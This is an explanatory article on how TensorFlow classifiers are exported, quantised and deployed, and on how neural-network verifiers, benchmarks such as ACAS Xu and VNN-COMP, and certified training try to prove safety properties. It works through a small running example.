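# Verified training and deployment of TensorFlow classifiers in safety-critical systems

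## From a TensorFlow training run to a program on a device

TensorFlow is an open-source library, developed at Google, for training and running neural networks. Many of these networks are classifiers, which assign an input, such as a camera image or a set of sensor readings, to one class from a fixed list. When a classifier is used in a car, an aircraft or a medical device, a wrong answer can injure someone. Such systems are safety-critical, and their engineers have to produce evidence that the software behaves acceptably before anyone relies on it. Some researchers try to supply that evidence as a mathematical proof about the network. These proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but the device runs a version of the network that has been converted, rounded and often compressed. How far a proof applies to the device depends on those steps.

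Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, began using an in-house system named DistBelief in 2011. *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Agarwal et al., 2015), the white paper that accompanied TensorFlow's first public release, reports that more than 50 teams at Google and its sister companies had put DistBelief networks into products. Google designed TensorFlow, the successor, so that the same computation could run on a phone or on hundreds of servers "with little or no change", because separate systems for large-scale training and small-scale deployment had been a lot of work to maintain. But in 2017 Google again separated the two when it announced TensorFlow Lite, software for phones and embedded devices that can run a network only after it has been converted.

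### The dataflow graph and the training loop

TensorFlow represents a computation as a dataflow graph. Each node is an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and the edges carry tensors (arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions) from one operation to the next. A typical layer of a network computes ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the layer's input, W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of biases, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. In the graph, this layer is a matrix multiplication followed by an addition and a ReLU. Variables store W and b. They are nodes whose contents persist between runs and which training can overwrite.

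An operation is a mathematical description, and a kernel is the code that carries it out on a given processor. *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Barham and colleagues, 2016), a fuller account of the design, describes a runtime with over 200 standard operations, where one operation can have several kernels, each specialised for a processor or a number type. The graph fixes which results an operation needs before it can start, but not the order in which a kernel adds up the products inside a matrix multiplication. The order makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds after each floating-point addition, so a different order can produce a slightly different sum. Two correct kernels for the same operation may therefore give results that differ in the last digits.

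Since version 2.0, released in 2019, TensorFlow by default runs each operation as the Python program reaches it. It builds a graph when the developer asks for one, and export still works from the graph.

Training also needs a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. To reduce the loss, the training program needs the gradient, which describes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. TensorFlow computes the gradient by automatic differentiation. It goes back through the graph from the loss to the weights and, for each operation on the way, adds a new node that computes that operation's factor in the derivative. These factors are multiplied together according to the chain rule.

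Suppose a network has a single weight w, output wx and loss L = (wx − y)², with w = 1, x = 2 and the correct answer y = 3. The output is 2 and the loss is 1. The squaring operation contributes a factor of 2(wx − y) = −2 and the multiplication contributes a factor of x = 2, so ∂L/∂w = −4. The simplest training method, stochastic gradient descent, then applies the rule w′ = w − α · ∂L/∂w, where α is a small step size called the learning rate. With α = 0.1, the new weight is 1.4, the output rises to 2.8 and the loss drops to 0.04. A real training loop does this for millions of weights at once. It reads a small batch of examples, computes the loss and the gradients, updates the weights and repeats, often for hours or days.

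The trained model is the network and its weights when training stops. TensorFlow can save it in two ways. A checkpoint file holds the values of the variables. The later SavedModel format also holds the graph, so another program can run the network without the original Python code. If training continues while TensorFlow writes a checkpoint, the file may contain all, some or none of the updates from the current step (Abadi et al., 2016). *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which the same training run on different platforms produced a 2.9% difference in accuracy. Any later proof therefore applies to one particular set of weights, and the file that holds them has to be kept because rerunning the training script may not reproduce them.

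### Properties, and why test accuracy does not establish them

The usual measure of a trained classifier is its accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled examples that the training loop never used. A proof aims at something else, a property: a precise statement that every input in a given set leads to an output in a given set. In symbols, for a network f,

for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)),

where P picks out the inputs and Q the acceptable outputs. The oldest benchmark in the field is ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks that turn five measurements, among them the distance and angles to another aircraft, into one of five pieces of advice. One of its properties requires that when the intruder is directly ahead and closing, the network never advises "clear of conflict". For image classifiers researchers more often ask for robustness, which means that no small change to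 a given image changes the answer.

For classifiers, it is convenient to state Q in terms of the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. A positive margin means that the correct class outscores that rival.

A very small network will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

m = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

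One can read h₁ as the score of the correct class and h₂ + 0.5 as the score of the only other class, so m is the margin. The property is that m > 0 for every input in the square with x₁ in [0.5, 0.7] and x₂ in [0.3, 0.5].

A test at the centre, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, gives h₁ = 1.0, h₂ = 0.2 and m = 0.3, so the classifier gets that input right. But this checks only one of the roughly 22 trillion input pairs that the square contains in 32-bit floating point, and a classifier for small greyscale images would have several hundred inputs instead of two. Random sampling can also easily miss rare failures. If the margin were negative in a corner covering a millionth of the square, ten thousand random tests would have roughly a 1% chance of landing in it.

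A classifier can be highly accurate in practice and still violate a property, because accuracy is an average over the collected examples, while a property covers every point of a region, including points that resemble nothing in the data. Cordeiro and colleagues recall an example from Szegedy and co-workers, who found that even the most accurate image networks could change their answer after a perturbation of the pixels too small for a person to see. That finding set off much of this research.

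A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network or find a counterexample, which is an input in the set that leads to a forbidden output. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes has to return "unknown", which is inconvenient but not misleading, whereas an unsound verifier can certify a network that violates the property. Soundness and completeness both depend on how one models the network, and most verifiers model it as a function on real numbers, without rounding.

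### Step by step to the device

#### Export

Export first removes what only training needs. The developer names the input and output of interest, and the software keeps the operations between them. It discards the loss, the gradient nodes and the code that updated the weights, and turns the variables into constants. These steps do not alter the function from input to output, but two kinds of layer do change their behaviour. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training to discourage over-reliance on any one of them, becomes the identity and is removed from the graph. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's values. During training it uses the mean and variance of the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. For export, the layer switches to fixed averages accumulated during training. The network is then a fixed function of a single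 input, which it must be before it makes sense to state a property of that function.

The fixed averages also allow a simplification. Suppose a layer computes Wx + b and batch normalisation follows directly, with no ReLU in between. Together they compute

y = γ · (Wx + b − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β,

where μ and σ² are the stored mean and variance, γ and β are two learned numbers, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each output channel has its own values. Since all of this is linear in x, the converter can merge it into the preceding layer and compute y = W′x + b′ with

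W′ = γW / √(σ² + ε)

b′ = γ(b − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β.

For example, with W = 2, b = 0.5, μ = 1.5, √(σ² + ε) = 2, γ = 3 and β = 0.2, the merged layer has W′ = 3 and b′ = −1.3, and both versions give 1.7 for x = 1. The merged network is the same function in exact arithmetic but a slightly different one on a computer, because the machine rounds W′ and b′ once in advance instead of rounding the intermediate results for each input.

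A verifier usually reads a copy of the network exported to an exchange format, most often ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange). The device needs a different file, which a different converter produces from the same trained model, so the device's file is not derived from the verifier's. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that there is no way back from the ONNX file to the original network, yet most publications on verification implicitly assume that a guarantee about the file also holds for the network.

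#### Quantisation

On the device's branch, the largest change to the function usually comes from quantisation, which replaces floating-point weights and values with low-precision numbers, typically 8-bit integers. This saves memory and lets the program use fast integer circuits. The rule for a real number x is

q = round(x/s) + z,

followed by clamping, which moves any result outside the integer range to the nearest end of it. The scale s is the size of one step. The zero point z is the integer that stands for the real number 0; exact zeros matter because many layers pad the edges of an image with them. To recover an approximate real value, one computes s(q − z).

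Suppose the values in a layer run from −1 to 1.55 and the integers from −128 to 127. The 255 steps between integers cover a width of 2.55, so the scale s is 0.01 and the zero point z is −28. The number 0.637 becomes round(63.7) − 28 = 36, which stands for 0.64. The error is 0.003, and inside the range it is at most half a step, 0.005. Outside the range the error has no such limit. The number 2 would become 172, but the clamp reduces that to 127, so the network uses 1.55 instead. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017) describes the method that TensorFlow Lite adopted, which sets the ranges for these intermediate values from what the network produced during training. An unusual input in service can push a value outside them.

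Jacob and colleagues also show how a whole layer can run without floating-point numbers. If subscripts 1, 2 and 3 mark the weights, the input and the output, each output integer is

q₃ = z₃ + M · Σ (q₁ − z₁)(q₂ − z₂), with M = s₁s₂/s₃.

All terms of the sum are integers, including the 32-bit bias, and the program adds them in a 32-bit accumulator. M is the only fraction. The program stores it as an integer and a shift by a power of two, accurate to at least 30 bits, so significant rounding happens only once per layer, when the result is reduced to 8 bits. Integer sums are also the same in any order as long as they do not overflow, which removes one source of differences between kernels' results. However, the quantized network's output is constant over whole regions of inputs and jumps between them, whereas the output of the network in the ONNX file varies continuously.

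Jacob and colleagues found that quantising after training worked well enough for large models but significantly reduced the accuracy of small ones. One cause was that different output channels shared a single scale, even though the ranges of their weights could differ by a factor of more than 100. They therefore simulated the rounding during training, with the weights still in floating point, so that the network could adapt to it. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, the current version of the scheme, also allows a separate scale for each channel's weights.

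#### The device file and what runs it

The converter outputs a .tflite file, the format of TensorFlow Lite, which Google renamed LiteRT in 2024. Quantisation is optional. Qualcomm's guide *Export a TensorFlow model to LiteRT* lists 32-bit floating point, 16-bit floating point and 8-bit integers as possible outputs. A 32-bit conversion aims to preserve the function and mainly changes how the file groups the operations. A 16-bit conversion rounds the weights to about three significant digits. The converter is a large program and can contain bugs.

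An interpreter on the device can then execute the file one operation at a time, calling a kernel for each. Alternatively, a compiler can translate the network into code for a particular processor, either in advance or when the application starts. *LiteRT* (Wang, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) presents LiteRT's newer interface, which uses a compiler. On an Android phone's graphics processor, it uses the OpenCL programming interface if the phone has it and falls back on OpenGL if not. One file can therefore run through different kernels on two phones in the same fleet.

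Even a single setting can change a program's numerical results. When TensorFlow 2.10 introduced optional faster kernels for certain ARM processors, TensorFlow (2022) warned of slightly different numerical results and advised users who had trouble to switch the kernels off through an environment variable. Using integers does not entirely remove such differences. An older copy of the quantisation specification on TensorFlow's site states that some hardware will deviate slightly and give results that are not bit-exact, and it offers no hard guarantees.

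The deployed program is the code, weights, libraries and hardware that together compute the output in service. It includes the steps before the network, such as resizing an image and scaling its pixel values, which the exported model often leaves out. These steps matter, and Cordeiro and colleagues cite a measured 6% difference in accuracy across whole image-recognition pipelines, including camera noise and image processing. They use the term "implementation gap" for the difference between the network that a proof is about and the program that runs.

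### Where TensorFlow stands now

Google no longer recommends TensorFlow for new work in generative AI. Version 2.21 appeared in March 2026, and *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21* (Kuppala and Witcher, 2026) announced that Google would limit future work on TensorFlow to security and bug fixes, updates to keep pace with other software, and the review of critical fixes from the community. It directed developers working on generative AI to Keras 3, a higher-level library that runs on several frameworks; JAX, Google's newer library for numerical computing; and PyTorch, which began at Facebook and is now used in more research papers than TensorFlow. In late November 2026, PyPI, the public index from which Python users install packages, still listed 2.21 as the current release.

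Maintenance mode is less of a drawback for safety-critical work than it sounds, because a product with a service life of ten or twenty years needs a stable base more than new features. TensorFlow is still widely used. The download counter pepy.tech recorded about 21 million downloads in a 30-day period after the release of version 2.21, though an unknown share came from automated build systems. The second most downloaded version over the preceding quarter was 1.15.5, from the 1.x line that version 2.0 replaced in 2019.

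The software that runs models on devices has separated from TensorFlow's training software and is in active development. 9to5Google reported in *Google renames TensorFlow Lite to LiteRT, TensorFlow brand remains* (2024) that Google chose the new name because the software had come to accept models from PyTorch, JAX and Keras. A year later, the TensorFlow team (2025) said it would remove the old Lite module from future TensorFlow packages. *Native Model Authoring for Edge with LiteRT Tensor API* (Yu, Khan and colleagues, October 2026) described converting a trained model, with PyTorch as the example, as the most common way to put one into production and the one Google recommends for most projects. A team that trains in PyTorch today may well go through the same kinds of conversion, and face the same questions about them, as a team that trained in TensorFlow in 2019.

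### Four places to put the evidence

Many verification researchers prove properties of the exported model, which current verifiers handle best, and some also train the network to make those properties easier to prove. Others want the proof to cover the deployed program itself, including its integer arithmetic, rounding and order of operations. A third group would secure the conversion from model to program, either by using a precisely defined model format and code that an auditor can trace back to the model, or by building the whole pipeline inside a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Aviation regulators and many safety engineers put more weight on how a team chose its data and trained, tested and implemented the network, and on independent monitors that intervene when the classifier goes wrong in service.

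## The case for checking the exported model

Most researchers in neural-network verification prove properties of the exported model because it is easier to reason about mathematically than ordinary software. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) models a trained network as a pure function, whose output depends only on its input. Ordinary software contains loops that may run an unknown number of times, and no algorithm can decide every question about every program. A typical classifier has no loops, only a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple functions such as ReLU, so a proof can settle a question about infinitely many of its inputs.

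Checking the exported model also has practical advantages. The ONNX file does not depend on the device, so a team needs to prove each property only once. Many verifiers read ONNX, so the team can repeat the check with a second tool. If a verifier finds a counterexample, engineers can run the deployed program on that input to see whether it fails too.

### The verification query

A verifier has to decide whether

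for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f\*(x)).

Cordeiro and colleagues write f\* instead of f because the verifier works on the ONNX translation of the trained model. P usually limits each input to a range, and Q usually compares outputs with each other or with fixed numbers. In the running example, P describes the square with x₁ in [0.5, 0.7] and x₂ in [0.3, 0.5], and Q is m > 0.

Verifiers check a property by searching for a counterexample. Queries in VNN-LIB, the language most verifiers accept, describe that counterexample. To check that a digit classifier outputs "7" for every image within a permitted range of a given image, the user asks for an image in that range on which some other digit scores at least as high as 7. The answer "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that no such image exists, so the property holds.

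Singh and colleagues distinguish local properties from global ones. A local property covers the neighbourhood of one test example, such as all rotations of one photograph of a car by up to a few degrees. A global property is defined without reference to an example, like the ACAS Xu rule about an intruder directly ahead, which covers every such encounter within the stated ranges. Global properties give stronger guarantees, but they are difficult to write for images because a single pixel has no meaning of its own.

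Many tools search quickly for a counterexample before attempting a proof. A common method is projected gradient descent, which resembles training except that the weights stay fixed and the input moves. The program computes how the margin changes with each input, takes a small step that lowers the margin, and moves the input back to the edge of the permitted region if the step left it. At the centre of the square in the running example, m does not change with x₁ and rises by 2 for each unit of x₂. The search therefore lowers x₂ until it reaches 0.3, where m is 0.1. Since m is still positive, the search has found no counterexample, but this does not prove that none exists.

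### Interval and linear bounds

A proof requires bounds on m that hold everywhere in the square. Bound propagation computes them layer by layer, and its simplest form tracks an interval for each value. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the lower end of its input's interval and each negative weight by the upper end. Swapping the ends gives the highest value. A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

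In the running example, x₁ + x₂ lies in [0.8, 1.2] and x₁ − x₂ lies in [0, 0.4]. Neither interval contains negative numbers, so h₁ lies in the first interval and h₂ in the second. For m = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5, the lower limit is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and the upper limit is 1.2 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.7. The interval [−0.1, 0.7] includes negative numbers, so the verifier has not proved that m is never negative.

The property is still true. For m to be −0.1, h₁ would have to be 0.8, which requires x₁ = 0.5, and h₂ would have to be 0.4, which requires x₁ = 0.7. Interval arithmetic does not detect this conflict because, after the first layer, it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent even though they depend on the same inputs.

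Linear bounds keep that information. Instead of two numbers, the verifier stores an expression in the inputs. Since x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are never negative on the square, the ReLUs leave them unchanged, and

m = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = 2x₂ − 0.5.

The input x₁ cancels out. With x₂ in [0.3, 0.5], m lies in [0.1, 0.5]. This proves the property for every point of the square and shows that the margin is always at least 0.1.

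This was an easy case, since neither ReLU ever received a negative number. Suppose that the property has to hold on a wider region, with x₁ in [0.3, 0.7] and x₂ still in [0.3, 0.5]. Now z = x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.2 to 0.4, so h₂ equals z in one part of the region and 0 in the other. Researchers call such a ReLU unstable. No single linear expression describes it, but two straight lines can enclose it. If z runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

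αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number between 0 and 1. Because m contains −h₂, a lower bound on m needs the upper line, which is h₂ ≤ ⅔(x₁ − x₂ + 0.2). Substituting it gives

m ≥ ⅓x₁ + (5/3)x₂ − 0.633.

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = x₂ = 0.3, where it is about −0.033. Plain intervals would give −0.3, so the linear bound is much closer to the true minimum of 0.1. It still fails to prove a true property. The difference of 0.133 between the bound and the true minimum is the gap between the line and the ReLU at that point.

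In a deeper network, the verifier starts from the output and works backwards, replacing each hidden value with one of its two lines, depending on the sign of its coefficient, until only the inputs remain. CROWN (2018) computes bounds this way. Its successor, α-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes α, using gradient steps like those in training, to make the final bound as high as possible. Other verifiers use zonotopes, which describe each value as a centre plus multiples of variables it shares with other values, so they also account for common inputs.

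All these calculations are sound in exact arithmetic because the true value always lies within the computed limits. They are incomplete because the limits may be too wide. Singh and colleagues describe the choice among them as a trade-off between computation and precision.

### Branch-and-bound, and why the exact problem is hard

A verifier can remove the error at an unstable ReLU by considering its two cases separately. On the wider region, if x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and m = 2x₂ − 0.5. If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ = 0 and m = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. In both cases m is at least 0.1, and the cases cover the whole region, so the property is true.

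This procedure is called branch-and-bound. The verifier computes a bound and, if it is not positive, picks an unstable ReLU, splits the problem in two and bounds each half. A branch with a positive bound needs no further work. The verifier keeps splitting the others until it has proved them all, found a counterexample or run out of time. Once every ReLU in a branch is fixed, the network is linear there and an exact answer is easy to compute. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks.

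Another option is to split the input region. Even interval bounds succeed on the original square if one splits it into three equal strips along x₁, because they then give m a lower bound of about 0.03 on each strip. Splitting works well for a network with five inputs, but less well for images, which have thousands. PyRAT, a verifier, splits the inputs on small problems and the ReLUs on larger ReLU networks.

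With n unstable ReLUs, there can be up to 2ⁿ cases. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds rule out most branches early, but nobody knows a method that avoids this growth for every network. In 2017, Guy Katz and co-workers showed that this verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. One can check a proposed solution to such a problem quickly, but a fast way of finding solutions would also give fast methods for thousands of other search problems for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

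Checking a claimed counterexample is easier than finding one. If the claim states which ReLUs are active, the network reduces to a set of linear inequalities, and standard algorithms quickly determine whether any input satisfies them.

For the hard half, one can translate a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the puzzle is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause is true. Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true. The example clause is false only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. The hidden unit ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 for that choice and 0 for the other seven true-or-false choices. Let the output y₁ be 1 minus the sum of all such units, so that with true-or-false inputs y₁ reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Fractions such as 0.5 could also make y₁ reach 1 without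 solving the puzzle. To exclude them, let y₂ be the sum of ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) over every variable a, where each term is 0 if a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 is then a solution to the puzzle, so a verifier that could always find such inputs quickly would solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester used an encoding of this kind to build a benchmark of 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables. It was part of the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three of the seven tools solved all 100, while the others solved between 10 and 59. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and even networks built from a hard puzzle can be manageable at this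 size.

### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

The ACAS Xu networks were the first prominent test of these ideas on a safety function. The 45 networks each have about 13,000 parameters and six ReLU layers. Each network scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system follows the one with the lowest score. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote nine properties for the original study. The benchmark now has ten. In the property about an intruder directly ahead, Q requires that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

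Katz and co-workers tried to verify these properties in 2017 with a program named Reluplex. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, to networks with ReLUs. Reluplex temporarily allows a ReLU's stored output to be inconsistent with its stored input. It repairs these inconsistencies one at a time and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repeated repairs fail, which avoids many of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations. It proved some of the properties and found counterexamples to others. Kaulen and colleagues report that the original run times ranged from seconds to days and that some runs did not finish.

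The benchmark now has 186 network-property pairs. Properties 1 to 4 apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each. In the 2025 competition, each tool had 116 seconds per pair. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum, solved all 186, and PyRAT solved 185. nnenum solved the first pair in the published list in 1.4 seconds without a graphics processor. Faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement from days to seconds since 2017, and developers have had years to tune their tools on these same problems. But the improvement is too large for these to explain all of it, and the newer tools also rely on much better bounds.

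The tools proved 139 of the pairs and found counterexamples for the other 47, so about a quarter of the statements were false. Some of these failures may be weak evidence of flaws in the original design, because researchers extended the first four properties to all 45 networks only in later work. But they show that a verifier can find violations within two minutes in networks that specialists built for a safety function.

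### From a TensorFlow model to a verifier

Marabou, which the Reluplex group released in 2019 as Reluplex's successor, has a Python interface with readers for both TensorFlow and ONNX files. The user gives the TensorFlow reader a saved graph and names the input and output. The reader follows the graph back from the output and translates each operation into linear equations and ReLU constraints. Reading the graph directly avoids a conversion, but it works only for operations that the reader supports.

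To verify a TensorFlow model today, users usually convert it to ONNX first. A converter such as tf2onnx writes the model's graph and weights to an ONNX file, and the user supplies the property to be proved in a separate VNN-LIB file. α,β-CROWN, a verifier developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, is built on PyTorch, so it converts the ONNX network to a PyTorch computation before calculating bounds. A TensorFlow model is therefore translated twice before the proof begins, and the proof assumes that both translations are correct.

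Engineers can now check an exported model fairly easily. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a worked example for the 2026 version of MATLAB, uses an add-on package to check the ACAS Xu networks in their original ONNX form. The check is the sixth step of a project on verifying and deploying the networks.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

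The most common objection to this approach is that it works only for toy networks. VNN-COMP provides the best evidence on this, because its organisers run all the tools themselves on rented cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or valid counterexample and none for "unknown". It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, which discourages guessing.

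α,β-CROWN won in 2025. It combines the linear bounds of α-CROWN with branch-and-bound and uses a graphics processor to work on many branches at once. The β in its name refers to a method of feeding the conditions of each branch, such as x₁ ≥ x₂ above, back into the bounds. In the regular track, whose benchmarks at least half of the participants had voted for, it solved 2,575 of 2,699 instances, or 95%. In the extended track, which contained the less popular benchmarks, it solved 606 of 749, or 81%. The organisers recorded no wrong answers for α,β-CROWN, though several other tools did give some.

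These totals make the field look slightly better than it is. One benchmark of very small sentence classifiers, safeNLP, supplied 1,080 of the instances in the regular track, and without it the share solved drops to 92%. Results also depend heavily on the tool. Vanderbilt University's NNV solved only 41% of the regular track. An instance also counts as solved when the tool finds a counterexample showing that the network violates the required property, as α,β-CROWN did in 1,082 of its 2,575 answers.

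The table gives α,β-CROWN's results in 2025 on seven of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Time limit per instance | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 20 s | 433 | 647 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advice) | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Vision transformer (images, 10 classes) | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |
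| Traffic signs (images, 43 classes) | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 43 | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (images, 100 classes) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet (images, 200 classes) | 3.6 million | 100 s | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | at most 20 min on average | 17 | 1 | 100% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every instance for VGG-16, an image network with 138 million parameters, but left more than a third unsolved for transformers with fewer than 80,000. Difficulty depends more on how many ReLUs are unstable over the region being checked, and how many operations are harder to enclose than a ReLU. The VGG-16 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, and changing one pixel leaves most ReLUs stable. A transformer also multiplies intermediate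 results with each other, which makes tight linear bounds harder to find.

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University demonstrated the role of unstable ReLUs with ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network to have more unstable ReLUs while computing the same function. On a set of instances that included these rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved 78% and PyRAT solved 35%. The original instances came from older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, on which both tools are close to perfect. Two files can therefore describe the same function but differ greatly in how hard they are to verify.

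Some choices in the benchmarks make the results look worse than they would in ordinary use. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers, the designers removed the images that plain CROWN could already verify, so the percentages cover only the harder ones. Other choices make the results look better. The designers made the transformers shallow and narrow and replaced one type of layer with another that is easier to verify. A benchmark based on the object detector YOLOv2 replaces the main part of the original network with a much smaller one. The regions are also often small. In the transformer benchmark, each pixel value may change by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. A benchmark on indoor robots allows camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. Larger regions make more ReLUs unstable, which can make the number of cases grow exponentially.

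The 2026 competition was larger. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,618 instances on 553 networks, with an average time limit of about two and a half minutes. The largest network was again VGG-16, and α,β-CROWN won again. Second place went to a new entrant, vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. PyRAT came third and NeuralSAT fourth. Marabou was not ranked in either year.

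The organisers also broadened the range of queries. A new version of VNN-LIB lets a query refer to several networks, or to the same network more than once. Ladner and colleagues describe benchmarks that only the new version can express, including one on whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic. A network is monotonic if an output moves in only one direction as an input rises, so the query has to compare two runs of the network.

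An entry named SuperSimple tested how much of this machinery is necessary. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, one of the organisers, limited it to a gradient search for counterexamples followed by linear bounds, with no branching. It finished ninth of 13 on a computer without a graphics processor. Kaulen meant it partly to indicate what non-specialists in verification can achieve with modest equipment.

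The objection about scale therefore holds for very large networks such as language models, which have billions of parameters, far more than any network in the VNN-COMP benchmarks. It is much weaker for the networks that engineers might put into an aircraft or a car. Collins Aerospace, an American maker of aircraft equipment, contributed a benchmark that it considers realistic for future avionics. The benchmark's three networks have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters and estimate the remaining life of a mechanical part from sensor data. In 2025, six of the seven tools solved all 62 instances. The objection partly applies to image classifiers with a few million parameters, because verifiers can often handle small changes to an image but not large ones.

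A team can also make its own network easier to verify by using certified training, which lowers a computed bound on the worst-case loss. Training for the CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, used CROWN's bounds.

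## The case for training with the property in view

A verifier can find a counterexample in a trained network, but it does not repair the network. Engineers then have to retrain and check again, and the new weights may fail on a different input. If the verifier returns "unknown", they have no counterexample to learn from. Some researchers conclude that checking after ordinary training is too late, and that the training loop should aim to satisfy the property.

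### How ordinarily trained networks fare

Small networks with few inputs can do fairly well without special training, as the ACAS Xu results show. Image classifiers do much worse. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained a network in the ordinary way on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. It misread only 0.65% of the test images. When a gradient search could change each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 27.7%. At 0.2 it was 99.6%, so the network was robust to changes of that size on almost none of the images.

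Adversarial training uses the same kind of search to alter images, then updates the weights on them. A network trained this way had an error rate of 2.4% under attack at 0.2, but Gowal and colleagues could not prove a useful guarantee for it, even though they gave their exact solver ten minutes per image. Verifiers have improved a great deal since then, but De Palma (2026) reports in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that they still fail to certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time.

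Without a proof, one has to rely on a search for failures, which can miss some. Gowal and colleagues show an image of an eight for which a search of 200 steps with ten random restarts found no harmful change within 0.1. An exhaustive search then found one that made the network misclassify the image as a two.

### Training on the worst-case margin

Certified training replaces the attack used in adversarial training with a computed bound. The simplest version, interval-bound training, computes this bound with interval arithmetic at every training step. Others had tried it before, but Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind found a loss and a schedule that made it stable. DeepMind published their code, which runs on TensorFlow.

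The training program first turns each training example into a box of permitted inputs and computes interval bounds for it, as a verifier does. In the running example, the lower bound on m is −0.1. Computing the bounds adds only about two passes through the network. Training a small MNIST network this way took Gowal and colleagues 3.5 seconds for each run through the training data, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and 8.5 seconds for adversarial training.

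The lower limit is the worst-case margin. With more than two classes, the program computes one for each rival class. Subtracting the two scores before bounding them can give a tighter limit. Suppose the scores are 3h and 2h, with h between 1 and 2. Bounding them separately gives a worst case of 3 − 4 = −1, but their difference is h, which is at least 1.

The program then applies the loss to the worst-case margin. For two classes, a standard loss is

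L(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)),

which falls as the margin rises. At the centre of the square, where m = 0.3, the loss is 0.554. At the interval bound of −0.1 it is 0.744. No input in the square can have a higher loss than that, so lowering this number lowers a ceiling on the loss for the whole square. If it drops below log 2, about 0.693, the bound is positive and the intervals alone prove the property.

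Training on the worst case alone tends to produce inaccurate networks, so Gowal and colleagues mix the two losses:

κ · L(centre) + (1 − κ) · L(worst case).

κ starts at 1, which is ordinary training, and slowly decreases to ½. In the running example, an equal mix of the ordinary and worst-case losses gives 0.649. This is below 0.693 but does not prove that the property holds, because only the worst-case loss is an upper bound.

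They also widen the box gradually. In the running example, let r be half the width of the square, up to 0.1. Interval arithmetic then lets each hidden value move by 2r in either direction, so the lower bound on the margin is 0.3 − 4r. The bound falls from 0.3 at the start to 0.1 when r is 0.05, and to −0.1 at full size. In a deep network with untrained weights, the intervals can grow at every layer until the bound is too loose to guide training. Starting from a single point and widening slowly gives the weights time to adapt.

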